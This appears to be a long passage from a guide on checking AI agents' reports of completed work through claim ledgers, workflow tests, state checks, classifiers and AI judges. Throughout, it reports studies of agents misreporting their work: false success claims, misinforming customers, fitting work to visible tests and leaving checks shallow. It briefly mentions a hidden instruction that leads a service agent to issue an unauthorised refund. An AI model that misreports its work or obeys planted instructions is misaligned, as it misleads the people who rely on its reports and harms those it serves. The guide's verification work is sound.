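> The merge is complete in my working copy as commit 4e1a9c2, but I have not confirmed that it has reached your pull request. After my last edit, I ran the 225 provider tests on that commit and all of them passed. I did not run any other tests. The full output is in provider-tests.log. I pushed the commit to the branch "provider-update" in the main repository, and the output of that command is in push.log. I have not yet checked whether the pull request tracks this branch or whether it still shows conflicts. If the latest commit on the pull request is not 4e1a9c2, the changes have not arrived.

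The rewritten report still includes the real progress but starts with the open question. It also describes what the reader would see if the delivery had failed. An agent that can write the last paragraph could often run the check itself, and the reader can reasonably send the report back and ask it to do so.

A correction can also withdraw too much of a report. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the tooltip case, where a good correction still lists the locations the agent updated and flags the chart button. Withdrawing the whole claim would hide useful work.

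*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) includes similar requirements in its instructions for agents that repeat published experiments. Agents must take every number in the write-up from the final code or data, and must omit or qualify anything they cannot verify. The write-up loses half its score if the number of runs it reports or the source it gives for a figure contradicts the logs.

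An agent can write such a report when the request is specific. In one session in *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a test of coding agents with simulated users, the user asked the agent to clarify the gaps in its evidence about a protected file. The agent replied that it could not compare the file's earlier contents with the final version because the first snapshot had not recorded them. It gave the file's final size and digital fingerprint, but did not treat an unchanged status in the version history as proof that the contents were the same. This is only one example, and the user had explicitly warned the agent against that inference.

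Yang and colleagues present reports in this form as a proposal, and nobody has tested whether they improve readers' decisions. The closest evidence comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), in which participants judged AI answers with the help of the source document, passages retrieved from it or a language model's explanation. They accepted answers least often when they had the passages. Those who had the explanation accepted more answers and had more trust in the AI that wrote them. The form of the supporting material can therefore change what readers accept, but this experiment did not involve reports on completed work.

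Evidence in a report could also make a false claim more convincing, as the green ticks may have done in the web-browsing study described earlier. An agent can cite the wrong log as easily as it can make a false claim, so a reader still needs to open the record behind the most important claim.

### Keeping a ledger of claims and evidence

For a long report, the reader can keep a claim-to-evidence ledger, a list that links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. A spreadsheet is enough, with a row for each claim and columns for the record, the version, the result and anything unresolved. The reader can then quickly see which claims have no record and rest only on the agent's word.

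*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents software that constructs such a ledger as a diagram. The software copies the session's messages, commands and outputs, groups them into pieces of work, and draws links that show, for example, which command produced a file or which test checked a change. A reader can start from the final claim and follow the links back to the original output.

In one of two worked examples, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. Its first version passed a test run. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing points in the network, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned only one passing run, but readers could see from the diagram that the first run had covered the route-finding and the later test had covered the safeguard.

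The copied records come directly from the session, but a language model groups and links them, and it can make mistakes. Kim and colleagues call the diagram an aid to auditing and keep the original records beside it so that readers can check the links. They did not test whether it helps readers find more errors or work faster.

### Reports on research and other written work

When an agent has written a market analysis or a research summary, the record includes the sources it cites and the data behind its figures. The reader can confirm that a quoted document exists, open the source behind the most important claim, and recompute one figure that affects the decision.

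Confirming that a document exists takes less than a minute if the link works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that commercial AI systems fabricated 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited. But a claim can be true even if its cited source does not exist. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that put the software company Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion. Other sources confirmed the figure, but the cited page was missing and a web archive had no record of it. When a source is missing, the reader should mark the claim as unverified until they find a real source for it.

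A working link may lead to a page that contradicts the claim. Another report in the same study stated that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the authority's own page. The timetable on that page gave the closing date as 3 November. A reader could have found the error in perhaps two minutes by opening the link and searching for "closed".

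This kind of error appears to be much more common than a broken link. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared the citations in AI-written research reports with the pages they cited. For the strongest models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39 to 77% of citations passed the factual accuracy check. For two leading models, accuracy fell by about 42% on average when the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150. A long list of sources is therefore not a sign that the claims match them.

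Even a source that supports the claim may be unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation and the relevant passage to the reliability of the source. When the decision is important, the reader also has to judge whether the source is reliable.

A reader needs the data and method behind a figure to recompute it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined a report that said removing half the connections in a small neural network had cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the change. The agent had halved the original figure based on an assumption about how the hardware would behave, and had measured no saving. A reader could have found the discrepancy by opening the results file, without running a new experiment.

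A reader checking a number against the data has to check its row, column and units as well as its value. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) shows that research agents may take a real number from their results and attach it to the wrong thing. A search for the number would then succeed even though the claim is false.

Researchers were recomputing published figures long before AI agents wrote papers. A program called statcheck recalculated p-values, a common measure of statistical significance, for about 250,000 results in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible, using only the average and the number of people. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their average cannot be 3.47, because a total of 69 gives 3.45 and 70 gives 3.50. These methods detect numbers that don't fit together, but they can miss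 a number that is arithmetically possible and belongs to a different group.

In casework, the record may be a set of forms, messages and appointments. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that pursue long cases on behalf of patients. The final summary clearly claimed completion in 717 runs, but in 233 of these (32%) the agent had not reached all the required outcomes. As with a coding report, a reviewer would need to check the summary against the record, matching each required step to an entry in the case file.

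### Why a correct outcome does not make this check redundant

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied three models acting as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They counted a run as a corrupt success if the agent reached the right result but broke a rule or misinformed someone on the way. The share of successful runs that were corrupt, mentioned earlier, ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 76% (shop) and 78% (airline) for Mistral-Large-3.

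An AI judge identified these violations. The researchers then inspected all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed 124 of them, so false alarms account for little of the result. However, the definition of a corrupt run was broad enough to include both skipping a required check and leaving a customer's question unanswered, and the score gave every violation the same weight. Some violations arose because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act. The models are also older than those now in use. The range therefore shows that checking outcomes alone can miss many procedural faults, but it doesn't show how many were serious.

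Advani points out that a run cannot be both a corrupt success and a false success, because the task must have succeeded in the first case and failed in the second. Testing the outcome can expose a false success, but it will miss a corrupt success unless the test also covers how the agent did the work and what it told people.

In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her membership as "regular", and then passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a "Gold member". The benchmark scored the run as a success because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. But a colleague who relied on the note, without taking a few seconds to compare it with the account record, might have given her compensation she was not entitled to.

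In another case, the agent moved a customer to the right flights on the right day but told him that the second flight left at 5 PM, when the record gave the departure time as 23:00. The customer would have expected to leave six hours too early. The agent also switched his refund to another payment method without asking him, after the airline's system rejected the one he had chosen.

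## Testing the claimed outcome through the user's own workflow

A workflow test checks a claimed outcome by doing the user's real task from the same starting point and under the same conditions as the user. If an agent reports that customers can log in again, the tester logs in as a customer. Software teams have long done something similar called "user acceptance testing", in which the people who will use a system try it before the organisation accepts it.

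People who couldn't follow the work record can still test the outcome in their own workflow. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that non-technical users find it harder to use unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. It adds that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI tool for code. The tool then generates the tests along with the code, so the same misunderstanding can affect both.

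The full procedure is as follows:

1. Write down what would count as success before reading the report.
2. Start where the user starts, with the user's account, data and permissions.
3. Do the whole task.
4. Try one condition that the report doesn't mention.
5. Look for the result in an independent place, such as the inbox, the ledger or the database.
6. Confirm that the test would have failed before the change.
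7. Repeat the test after a restart or a delay.

The tester can use the expected-loss rule described earlier to decide which outcomes need all seven steps. If the task has side effects, such as a payment, the tester can make one small real payment and reverse it, or work in a copy of the system. A copy is safer, but passing the test there doesn't show that the live system works.

### Deciding what success looks like

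Someone who reads the report before testing is likely to test whatever the agent described. In the dropdown case from Yang and colleagues discussed earlier, the agent had updated one form but not the controls in the page's table. A reader who opened only that form would have seen a working dropdown and accepted the claim.

In the logged session, inspecting the code revealed the gap. A workflow test would have revealed it too, if the reader had first written a condition such as "Wherever I enter a domain on this page, I can pick it from a list." To test that condition, the reader would have had to add one entry to the table and edit another, and both times would have found a text box instead of a list.

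The person who needs the outcome should also write down the expected result. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, includes checks that target the right behaviour but expect the wrong answer. The agents' own tests were poor evidence of success. When an agent had passed the previous stage, 28.7% of the stages on which its own tests passed still failed the benchmark's hidden tests, rising to 75.5% when it had failed the previous stage.

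The agent needs to know the required outcome but should not have the exact test. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if a coding agent can run its checker while working, a passing score doesn't show that it built what the user asked for. The builders in *AgentSWE* likewise fitted their work to the examples they could see. A tester can tell the agent that every domain field must offer a list, but not which entries they will edit or what data they will use.

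### Following the user's path to the end

An agent can make a change that never reaches the user. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, a service returned 100 results per search unless the request specified a different number. The agent raised this default to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page and search again to "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings". But the page's search and refresh functions both specified 100 results, so neither used the new default. A tester who sent a request directly to the service without specifying a number could have received the longer list and accepted the claim, while a search on the page would have shown that results still stopped at 100.

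The plugin case shows the same problem with a test that replaced part of the user's system. The user wanted a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, to start without hanging. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. The user immediately tried it in OpenCode, and it hung. The test never used OpenCode's actual services, so it could not reveal problems in how the plugin worked with them.

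*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined every unsuccessful run in its tests and found that in 75.3% of them, the agent either left out a relevant check of the user's workflow or checked a substitute such as a helper or stub. For example, an internal routine for merging data could pass the agent's own test while the live service still behaved as before. The figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents skipped the same checks and succeeded anyway.

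The user's conditions include their machine and their permissions. In one session in Yang and colleagues' data, an agent reported that it had pushed a fix for a check that was failing on Windows. After more attempted repairs, the user found that the automated checks still failed and offered to move the session to a Windows machine. Permissions can also affect the result. If an agent reports that customers can download their invoices, a tester with an administrator's account may succeed even if customers cannot, because administrators can open every file.

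Doing the whole task can reveal gaps that a short demonstration would miss. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) had agents write substantial programs without access to the originals. One was a program for building software written in C. It passed all the tests the agents had generated, but at first it could build little beyond a simple example. The researchers then used it to build 17 software packages and three configurations of the Linux kernel. This exposed several missing and incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

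The same study found a simpler version of the problem in the agents' copy of "less", a program for reading text one screen at a time. The copy accepted eleven command-line options that had no effect. A tester who only checked that the program accepted each option would have passed all eleven. To find the fault, the tester had to use an option for its purpose and see whether the display changed.

### Trying a condition the report leaves out

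An agent's report usually describes the situation the agent had in mind, so situations it leaves out are a good place to look for failures. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a task required database indexes, which speed up searches, on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent announced, "All tasks complete." However, if a table's keys already had the new structure, the agent's code stopped before adding any missing indexes. A tester could have found this by running the code on a table that had the new key structure but lacked some of the indexes.

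Testing one extra condition won't cover everything, so the tester should choose one that users are likely to meet. Existing data is a good choice if the agent probably tested with new data. Other conditions that can reveal problems include a search that returns nothing, a second user working at the same time, or a file much larger than the example. If the agent describes how it handled one of these, the tester should pick another.

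### Looking for the result somewhere else

An application can display a success message without having changed anything, and an agent can misread the display. In a small experiment, browser agents had to log in to a practice website. The page shows a "Login" link, which changes to "Logout" after login. In 34 of 89 runs, an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B reported success although it was not logged in. In one of these runs, it logged in, correctly took the Logout link as evidence of success, and then clicked the link, which logged it out. The Login link reappeared, and the agent reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

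A separate program caught these failures by inspecting the page after the agent had stopped. It checked for the Logout link, a test that the experimenter had chosen before the run and not shown to the agent. One person designed, ran and checked the experiment, and two other models completed the login correctly in all 20 of their runs, so the failure rate can't be generalised to other browser agents. The case does show that an agent can cite something that is really on the screen as proof of a claim when it shows the opposite.

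A tester can check a refund independently in the payment ledger or the customer's bank statement. A message should be checked in the recipient's inbox, because an entry in the sent folder doesn't show that it arrived. For a changed address, the tester can look at another part of the system that uses it, such as the next delivery label. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, disagreement between parts of a program accounted for 32.4% of failures on tasks that no model completed, against 2.6% on tasks that some models solved.

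Letting the user see the result directly may also help. Where Advani's simulated telecoms customers could see the state of the system, only 3% of failures were false successes, though other differences between the tasks could explain the low rate.

### Making sure the test can fail

A test provides no evidence for a claim if it would have given the same result without the agent's work. In the login case, the practice website displayed the Login link before the agent did anything. In the query-limit case, a tester whose account had only 60 findings would see all 60 both before and after the change. The tester would need an account with more than 100 findings and a count of them from the database. With 250 findings, for example, the page would stop at 100 if the fix had failed and list all 250 if it had worked.

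The easiest way to confirm that a test can fail is to run it before giving the agent the task. The tester then sees the fault, records the exact steps and repeats them after the agent has finished. If the agent has already changed the system, the tester may be able to run the test on the previous version. When neither is possible, the tester can at least work out what the screen would have shown if the agent had changed nothing.

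Software benchmarks use the same principle in their "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has done the task. The hidden tests in *FeatureArc* are of this kind. Running tests on the original code also helps to interpret a failure, because the fault may have been there before the agent started. In *FeatureArc*, agents whose final tests failed usually dismissed the result without making this comparison.

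A change can also work once and then disappear. A program may hold a new setting only in memory and lose it on restart, or it may keep running an old version until someone restarts it. A refund may appear as pending and fail two days later. The tester should close the application, log in again and repeat the task, and set a reminder to check any result that takes time to settle.

How long the reader waits before confirming a result should depend on the process. A restart is enough to test a changed setting, but testing a claim that an agent has repaired a monthly billing run requires a full run, either at the end of the month or on a copy of last month's data. Until then, the reader can accept the change provisionally and record the date of the next check.

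### How researchers check AI-written code

Few people seem to follow anything like the full procedure. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed written accounts from a survey of researchers who program, most of them at US universities. Each respondent described one recent task they had used an AI tool for, and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. The table gives the main checks reported in the 506 accounts detailed enough to classify, some of which described more than one check.

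| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other image | 16.2% |
| Relied on their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a set of tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

Running the code begins a workflow test, but O'Brien and colleagues' category for this check includes people who only confirmed that the code ran without errors. Code that silently drops half the rows of a dataset can run without errors. About half the accounts (49.2%) described a single kind of check.

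The shares are probably too low for some checks, because the study counted only what respondents explicitly wrote. Someone who mentioned looking at a plot must have run the code, but the researchers recorded that only if the respondent said so. The survey dates from mid-2025, and most respondents named ChatGPT as their main tool. Many probably ran the code themselves rather than receiving an agent's report that it worked, so people who delegate to agents may check differently.

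Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably associated with the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their ability to do the task. An organisation that wants to know how well someone tested a result therefore needs to ask which checks they did rather than how confident they are.

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) provides some support for combining checks. In the study, 20 participants reviewed an agent's finished work, in one condition with a diagram of the steps the agent had taken. Participants who used the diagram, inspected the output and cross-checked it judged the work correctly in 11 of 13 sessions. In one task, the agent had failed to write results to a third spreadsheet tab, and the diagram showed this as a missing branch. But participants chose their own checks, so those who combined several may also have been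 more careful in other ways.

### Passing tests and usable work

METR (2026) compared automated tests with the judgement of software maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults from public projects, with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The fixes covered 95 faults and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each fix, without being told who or what had written it.

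Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good work, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate received a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points higher on average on the automated tests than with the maintainers. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automated tests.

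The results changed little when METR counted any fix that a maintainer judged more than 80% ready as acceptable. The tests were much better at identifying bad fixes than good ones. Maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 faults, and found only one fault for which the tests had rejected a valid fix. A failed test of this kind therefore gives the reader of a work report a strong reason to reject the work, but a pass is a weaker reason to accept it.

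Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code, which a workflow test might have revealed. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's standards, and a user would see nothing wrong with them. The gap therefore does not measure how many faults a workflow test would find. The maintainers also read the fixes without their usual automated checks, and the agents could not respond to feedback, which human developers can normally do.

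METR's newer study improves on its earlier comparison, in which METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. However, the human-written fixes for the software faults in the newer study changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one. The newer study therefore gives little indication of how test results would compare with maintainers' judgments on larger pieces of work.

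The cases above show that a workflow test can catch errors that other checks miss, but not how many it catches or whether it is worth the time in ordinary use. None of these studies is a controlled trial of workflow testing, which would randomly assign people to either test reports through the user's real task or check them as usual, then compare how many false reports each group accepted.

### Agents that test through a browser

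An agent can carry out part of a workflow test. In an engineering post from March 2026, Anthropic describes a system in which one agent plans an application, another builds it and a third evaluates it. The evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tests the connections to the server and the state of the database. Anthropic added this step because applications from its earlier systems often looked impressive but had real faults that showed up when someone tried to use them.

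ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* summarises that earlier work. The model, Claude, tended to mark features as complete after running unit tests or sending requests directly to the server, without following the task from start to finish. When building a copy of Claude's chat website, the agent therefore began each session by starting a chat, sending a message and confirming that it received a reply. It did this before adding new features so that it would not build on something broken.

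In the newer system, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what "done" meant before the builder wrote any code. One stage, a level editor for computer games, had 27 criteria. This follows the advice to set conditions first, but it also means the builder knows what the evaluator will test. *Building to the Test* describes this risk. A person can reduce it by withholding one or two tests of their own.

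Anthropic compared the system with a single agent by asking each to create a program for making video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's application looked reasonable when it opened, and characters appeared on the screen, but they didn't respond to the controls. The larger system's application produced a playable game, though one character overlapped with a platform and a wall blocked the way forward. This application cost over 20 times as much to create. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from testing in the browser, because it used only one request and the larger system also had a planning agent that expanded that request.

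In a later trial with Claude Opus 4.6, the system built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but didn't capture microphone sound, and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. A test that only checked for a record button would have passed. The evaluator couldn't hear the music, so it was less useful for judging the quality of the result.

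Anthropic had to revise the evaluator's instructions over several rounds. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but rated them unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious faults. After the revisions, it still missed faults in parts of the application it had not tested thoroughly. With the stronger model, Anthropic found that the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the builder could already do reliably but remained useful for harder ones.

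A person can instead have the agent operate the browser, then judge the results themselves. *Your coding agent should watch its own work run* (2026) describes a routine in which the developer names the tasks that matter for a change, such as submitting a form or opening a page with no data to display. The agent performs each task in a live browser and takes a screenshot at every step. The developer then looks at the screenshots rather than the agent's summary of them.

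The same developer had once asked for tests that would follow whole tasks, and the agent had advised that this would be "overkill". The developer thinks the agent was counting the hours a person would need to set them up. If an agent sets up the tests, they take much less of a person's time, so more checks become worthwhile under the expected-loss rule. The person still needs to confirm that the screenshots cover the right account, version and starting point. Doing one of the tasks by hand is a quick way to check whether the screenshots match what a user sees.

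### What a workflow test can miss

Trying one path leaves the others untested. If a shop's website supports four browsers, three types of account and five methods of payment, there are 60 possible combinations, and a successful order tests only one of them. The tester can prioritise the combinations that most customers use and those where a failure would do the most harm, but the results will still not fully support a claim that "checkout works".

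Security faults are especially easy to miss because the user's task can succeed despite them. A login page that accepts the correct password may also accept a wrong one. The tester can try a few actions that should be blocked, such as opening another customer's invoice, but an attacker may find a route the tester never considered. Yang and colleagues warn that a reviewer who accepts an unsupported claim about security may skip a security check or rely on a fix that is missing from the running version. Security claims need a specialist review as well as a workflow test.

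Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable test would run. A program with missing database indexes may seem fast with a few hundred entries and become unusable with millions. An agent's deletion of the wrong backups may go unnoticed until someone needs to restore one. To catch these harms, the tester has to simulate the later condition, for example by loading a large data set or restoring a backup on a spare machine.

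A failed workflow test also doesn't show which step caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The agent made the decision one step before it issued the refund, so someone who sees the wrong refund might blame the wrong step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an early mistake may not surface until a much later step fails.

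Language models cannot yet reliably identify which step caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* reports a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for this task. The paper proposes changing one step, running the work again and checking whether the outcome changes. This provides better evidence than reading the log, but it requires a system in which someone can safely repeat the work.

The person deciding whether to accept the report can reject it without knowing why the work failed, and send back the steps they took, the data they used and the result they saw. One user in Yang and colleagues' sample did this after an agent claimed to have fixed an error in a display. The user rebuilt the program, tried it with a new saved session and reported that it was still broken, which gave the agent a specific failure to reproduce. If a failure is surprising, the tester should repeat the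 test before rejecting the report, because a wrong password or an expired account can look like a fault in the agent's work.

### When there is nothing to run

A user can't test a market analysis by running it, as they could with software, and may not be able to repeat the agent's work. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems for automated research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. The survey also lists ways a research claim can fail even when the paper looks complete. For example, the agent may have compared its result with a weak alternative, or chosen the best of many attempts afterwards.

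People use a market analysis to make a decision, so a workflow test follows the analysis through to that decision, using the user's own figures. Like these users, scientists who program often don't know what the correct result should look like. Some scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' study compared the output with a result they already knew, and a company can do the same with its own sales figures.

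Suppose a company that installs home chargers for electric cars is considering a second depot. An agent reports that 20,000 households in the new region will buy a charger next year at £900 each, that the company can win 20% of them, and that it should open the depot. The table applies the procedure to this case.

| Step | Test of the market analysis |
|---|---|
| Set the condition first | The depot needs sales of at least £3 million a year |
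| Start where the user starts | Use the company's own prices and the area its vans can reach |
| Do the whole task | Calculate the depot's sales: 20,000 × 20% × £900 = £3.6 million |
| Try an unmentioned condition | If the price fell to £720, sales would be £2.88 million, which is too low |
| Look in an independent place | Apply the method to the existing region and compare the result with the sales ledger |
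| Confirm that the test can fail | Apply the method to a region where the company had to close a depot |
| Repeat after a delay | Take advance orders for six weeks before signing a lease |

The comparison with the ledger is the most informative of these because the company already knows its actual sales in the existing region. Suppose the agent's method estimates that the region has 15,000 buyers and that the company wins 20% of them. At £900 each, sales would be £2.7 million, but the ledger shows £1.8 million, so the method has overestimated sales by half. If it is wrong by the same proportion in the new region, sales there will be about £2.4 million instead of £3.6 million, and the depot will not reach the £3 million it needs.

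This result gives the company a reason to withhold acceptance and ask the agent to explain the difference, though it doesn't prove that the depot would fail, because the regions may differ. The company can then apply the same method to the closed depot. If the method also predicts strong sales there, it probably can't distinguish a good location from a bad one, and the company should not rely on its recommendation even if every source in the report is genuine.

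## Using automated checks and AI judges

A workflow test takes a person's time, so an organisation that receives thousands of reports can run one on only a few. Software can examine the rest in three ways. A state check is a fixed program that looks up the result of an action, such as a refund in a payment ledger. A classifier gives each report a suspicion score based on statistical patterns in past reports. An AI judge reads the report, with or without the work record, and gives a verdict.

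### State checks

To write a state check, someone has to decide what the system should contain if the claim is true. For "I refunded $120 on order 81", the program would search the payment system for a refund of that amount on that order, dated after the customer's request. The agent's wording doesn't affect the answer. The check needs read access to the system, and it works only if the system stores the result of the agent's action.

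In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built state checks for 33 desktop applications and compared them with an AI judge on 120 completed tasks. The checks agreed with human reviewers on 113 tasks, while the judge did so on 95. Both used the same list of requirements, but the judge worked from screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions. It could miss a mistake that barely showed on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, whereas the state checks read the cells directly.

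State checks can also be wrong. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each check's verdict with that of a language model that had inspected the run. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks, and the check was wrong in 76 of these. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76, and agreement with human reviewers rose from 85% to 94%. The procedure finds faults only when the check and the model disagree, so it misses errors that both make.

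A badly designed search can make a true claim look false. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements in which a coordinating agent said it had fixed something in a platform's code. They searched for each fix in the file the agent had named and could not confirm four. The code for two of these was in a different file, and the code for a third was in a folder outside the search. The code for the fourth was present, and the researchers could not reproduce their negative result. The agent did not reliably say where its fixes were, but none of the four cases clearly shows a missing fix. The sample is tiny, and one of the researchers operates the agent.

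A state check covers only the conditions its author thought of. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told a user it had booked a flight, although it had never looked at the confirmation page. The agent then created two real calendar events for the flights, marked "confirmed". A check of the calendar would have passed, so the checking program needed to look up the reservation. Some requirements are hard to express as a lookup. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks for this reason, and give the example of deciding whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes.

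### Classifiers that flag suspicious reports

An organisation can use a classifier without specifying what the system should contain. In June 2026, Advani published a test of several classifiers on the customer-service runs described earlier. The classifiers count the words and word pairs in a text, give more weight to those that are rare in other texts, and learn from labelled runs which ones tend to accompany false success. The most informative included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". Scoring a report takes about a thousandth of a second, so an organisation can score every one. But flagging a message as suspicious doesn't show whether the refund exists.

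Advani measured performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. On tasks absent from the training data, one word-frequency classifier scored 0.83 and a simpler one scored 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

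The scores fell below 0.70 when the classifiers were trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new business raised the simpler classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. An organisation therefore needs examples from its own work, and someone has to establish the true outcome of each.

The test is also partly circular, because Advani used phrases such as "has been processed" to label the false successes. A classifier could have learned the labelling phrases instead of signs of failure. This is probably not the main explanation for the score, since removing the 30 most informative terms hardly changed it, and neither did hiding the closing message.

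The next table shows counts per 1,000 claims of success, inferred from the published rates for one classifier. The rates imply that about 70 of the 1,000 claims were false, which matches the 7% estimated earlier from the same data.

| Reports sent to a person | False successes caught | False successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 200 | 62 | 8 | 138 |

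If reviewers have time for 100 reports and use the classifier to choose them, half will contain a false success, compared with 7% in a random sample. These figures are probably too favourable for unfamiliar tasks, because they imply an AUROC above 0.9, close to the 0.94 the classifier scored when it had already seen other runs of the same tasks.

### AI judges that read the whole task

Advani also gave 295 of the customer-service transcripts to five AI judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. He tried five ways of presenting the task: the judge read the full transcript, read it without the closing message, followed a checklist, saw only the customer's requests and the tool activity, or went through the conversation turn by turn. No combination of judge and method scored above 0.65, and most were close to chance. Three of the judges did no better when given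 the full specification of the task, which the agent had not had.

The judges gave credit for confident closing messages, as an earlier section described. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64, the best of any judge but still far below the classifiers' scores.

Two of Advani's other comparisons are weaker than they look. He reports that when each tool flagged a tenth of its cases, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But nearly half the judge's cases were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have caught little more than a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of its cases. He also reports that the best judge scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, the test with personal apps. There, the judges had to separate failures that agents had reported as successes from failures that agents had admitted. A perfect judge would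 conclude that both groups had failed, so it would also score about 0.5.

### FaithDetector and single claims

Yang and colleagues had much better results with FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete coding report and the record of the work up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. It identifies the checkable claims, compares each with the record using the researchers' four categories of false claim as a guide, and returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason. The researchers compared FaithDetector with giving the same model the same report and record and simply asking, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

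The table gives the published rates for 2,356 claims, followed by counts per 1,000 claims inferred from those rates. The rates imply about 205 unfaithful claims per 1,000, or 206 with the table's rounding.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims caught) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims caught, per 1,000 claims | 179 | 123 |
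| Unfaithful claims missed, per 1,000 claims | 27 | 83 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 claims | 18 | 33 |

About 21% of all claims were wrong. Among claims that were not flagged, about 3% were wrong with FaithDetector and about 10% with the plain request. FaithDetector also raised few false alarms, roughly one for every ten reports.

False alarms would matter more if false claims were rarer. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 claims were false, and the detector still caught the same share of false claims and wrongly flagged the same share of true ones. It would catch 17 false claims and raise 22 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be wrong.

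FaithDetector caught the false claim about "infinite scroll" described earlier, which the plain request missed. It also flagged the installation claim from the same section. The researchers had accepted that claim, although nobody had looked for the new file afterwards. A strict detector can therefore lead people to check claims that are well supported.

Yang and colleagues scored only claims that they had already labelled, so the test doesn't measure how many others the detector missed. They also warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's. All the sessions came from public software projects. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the four categories rather than from other differences in the instructions.

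### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The results can be compared using AUROC, which, for a tool that answers only yes or no, is the average of the share of false claims the tool flags and the share of true claims it does not flag. By this calculation, FaithDetector scores 0.92 and the plain request 0.78. Even the plain request did better than any of Advani's judges, so FaithDetector's design cannot be the only reason Yang and colleagues got better results.

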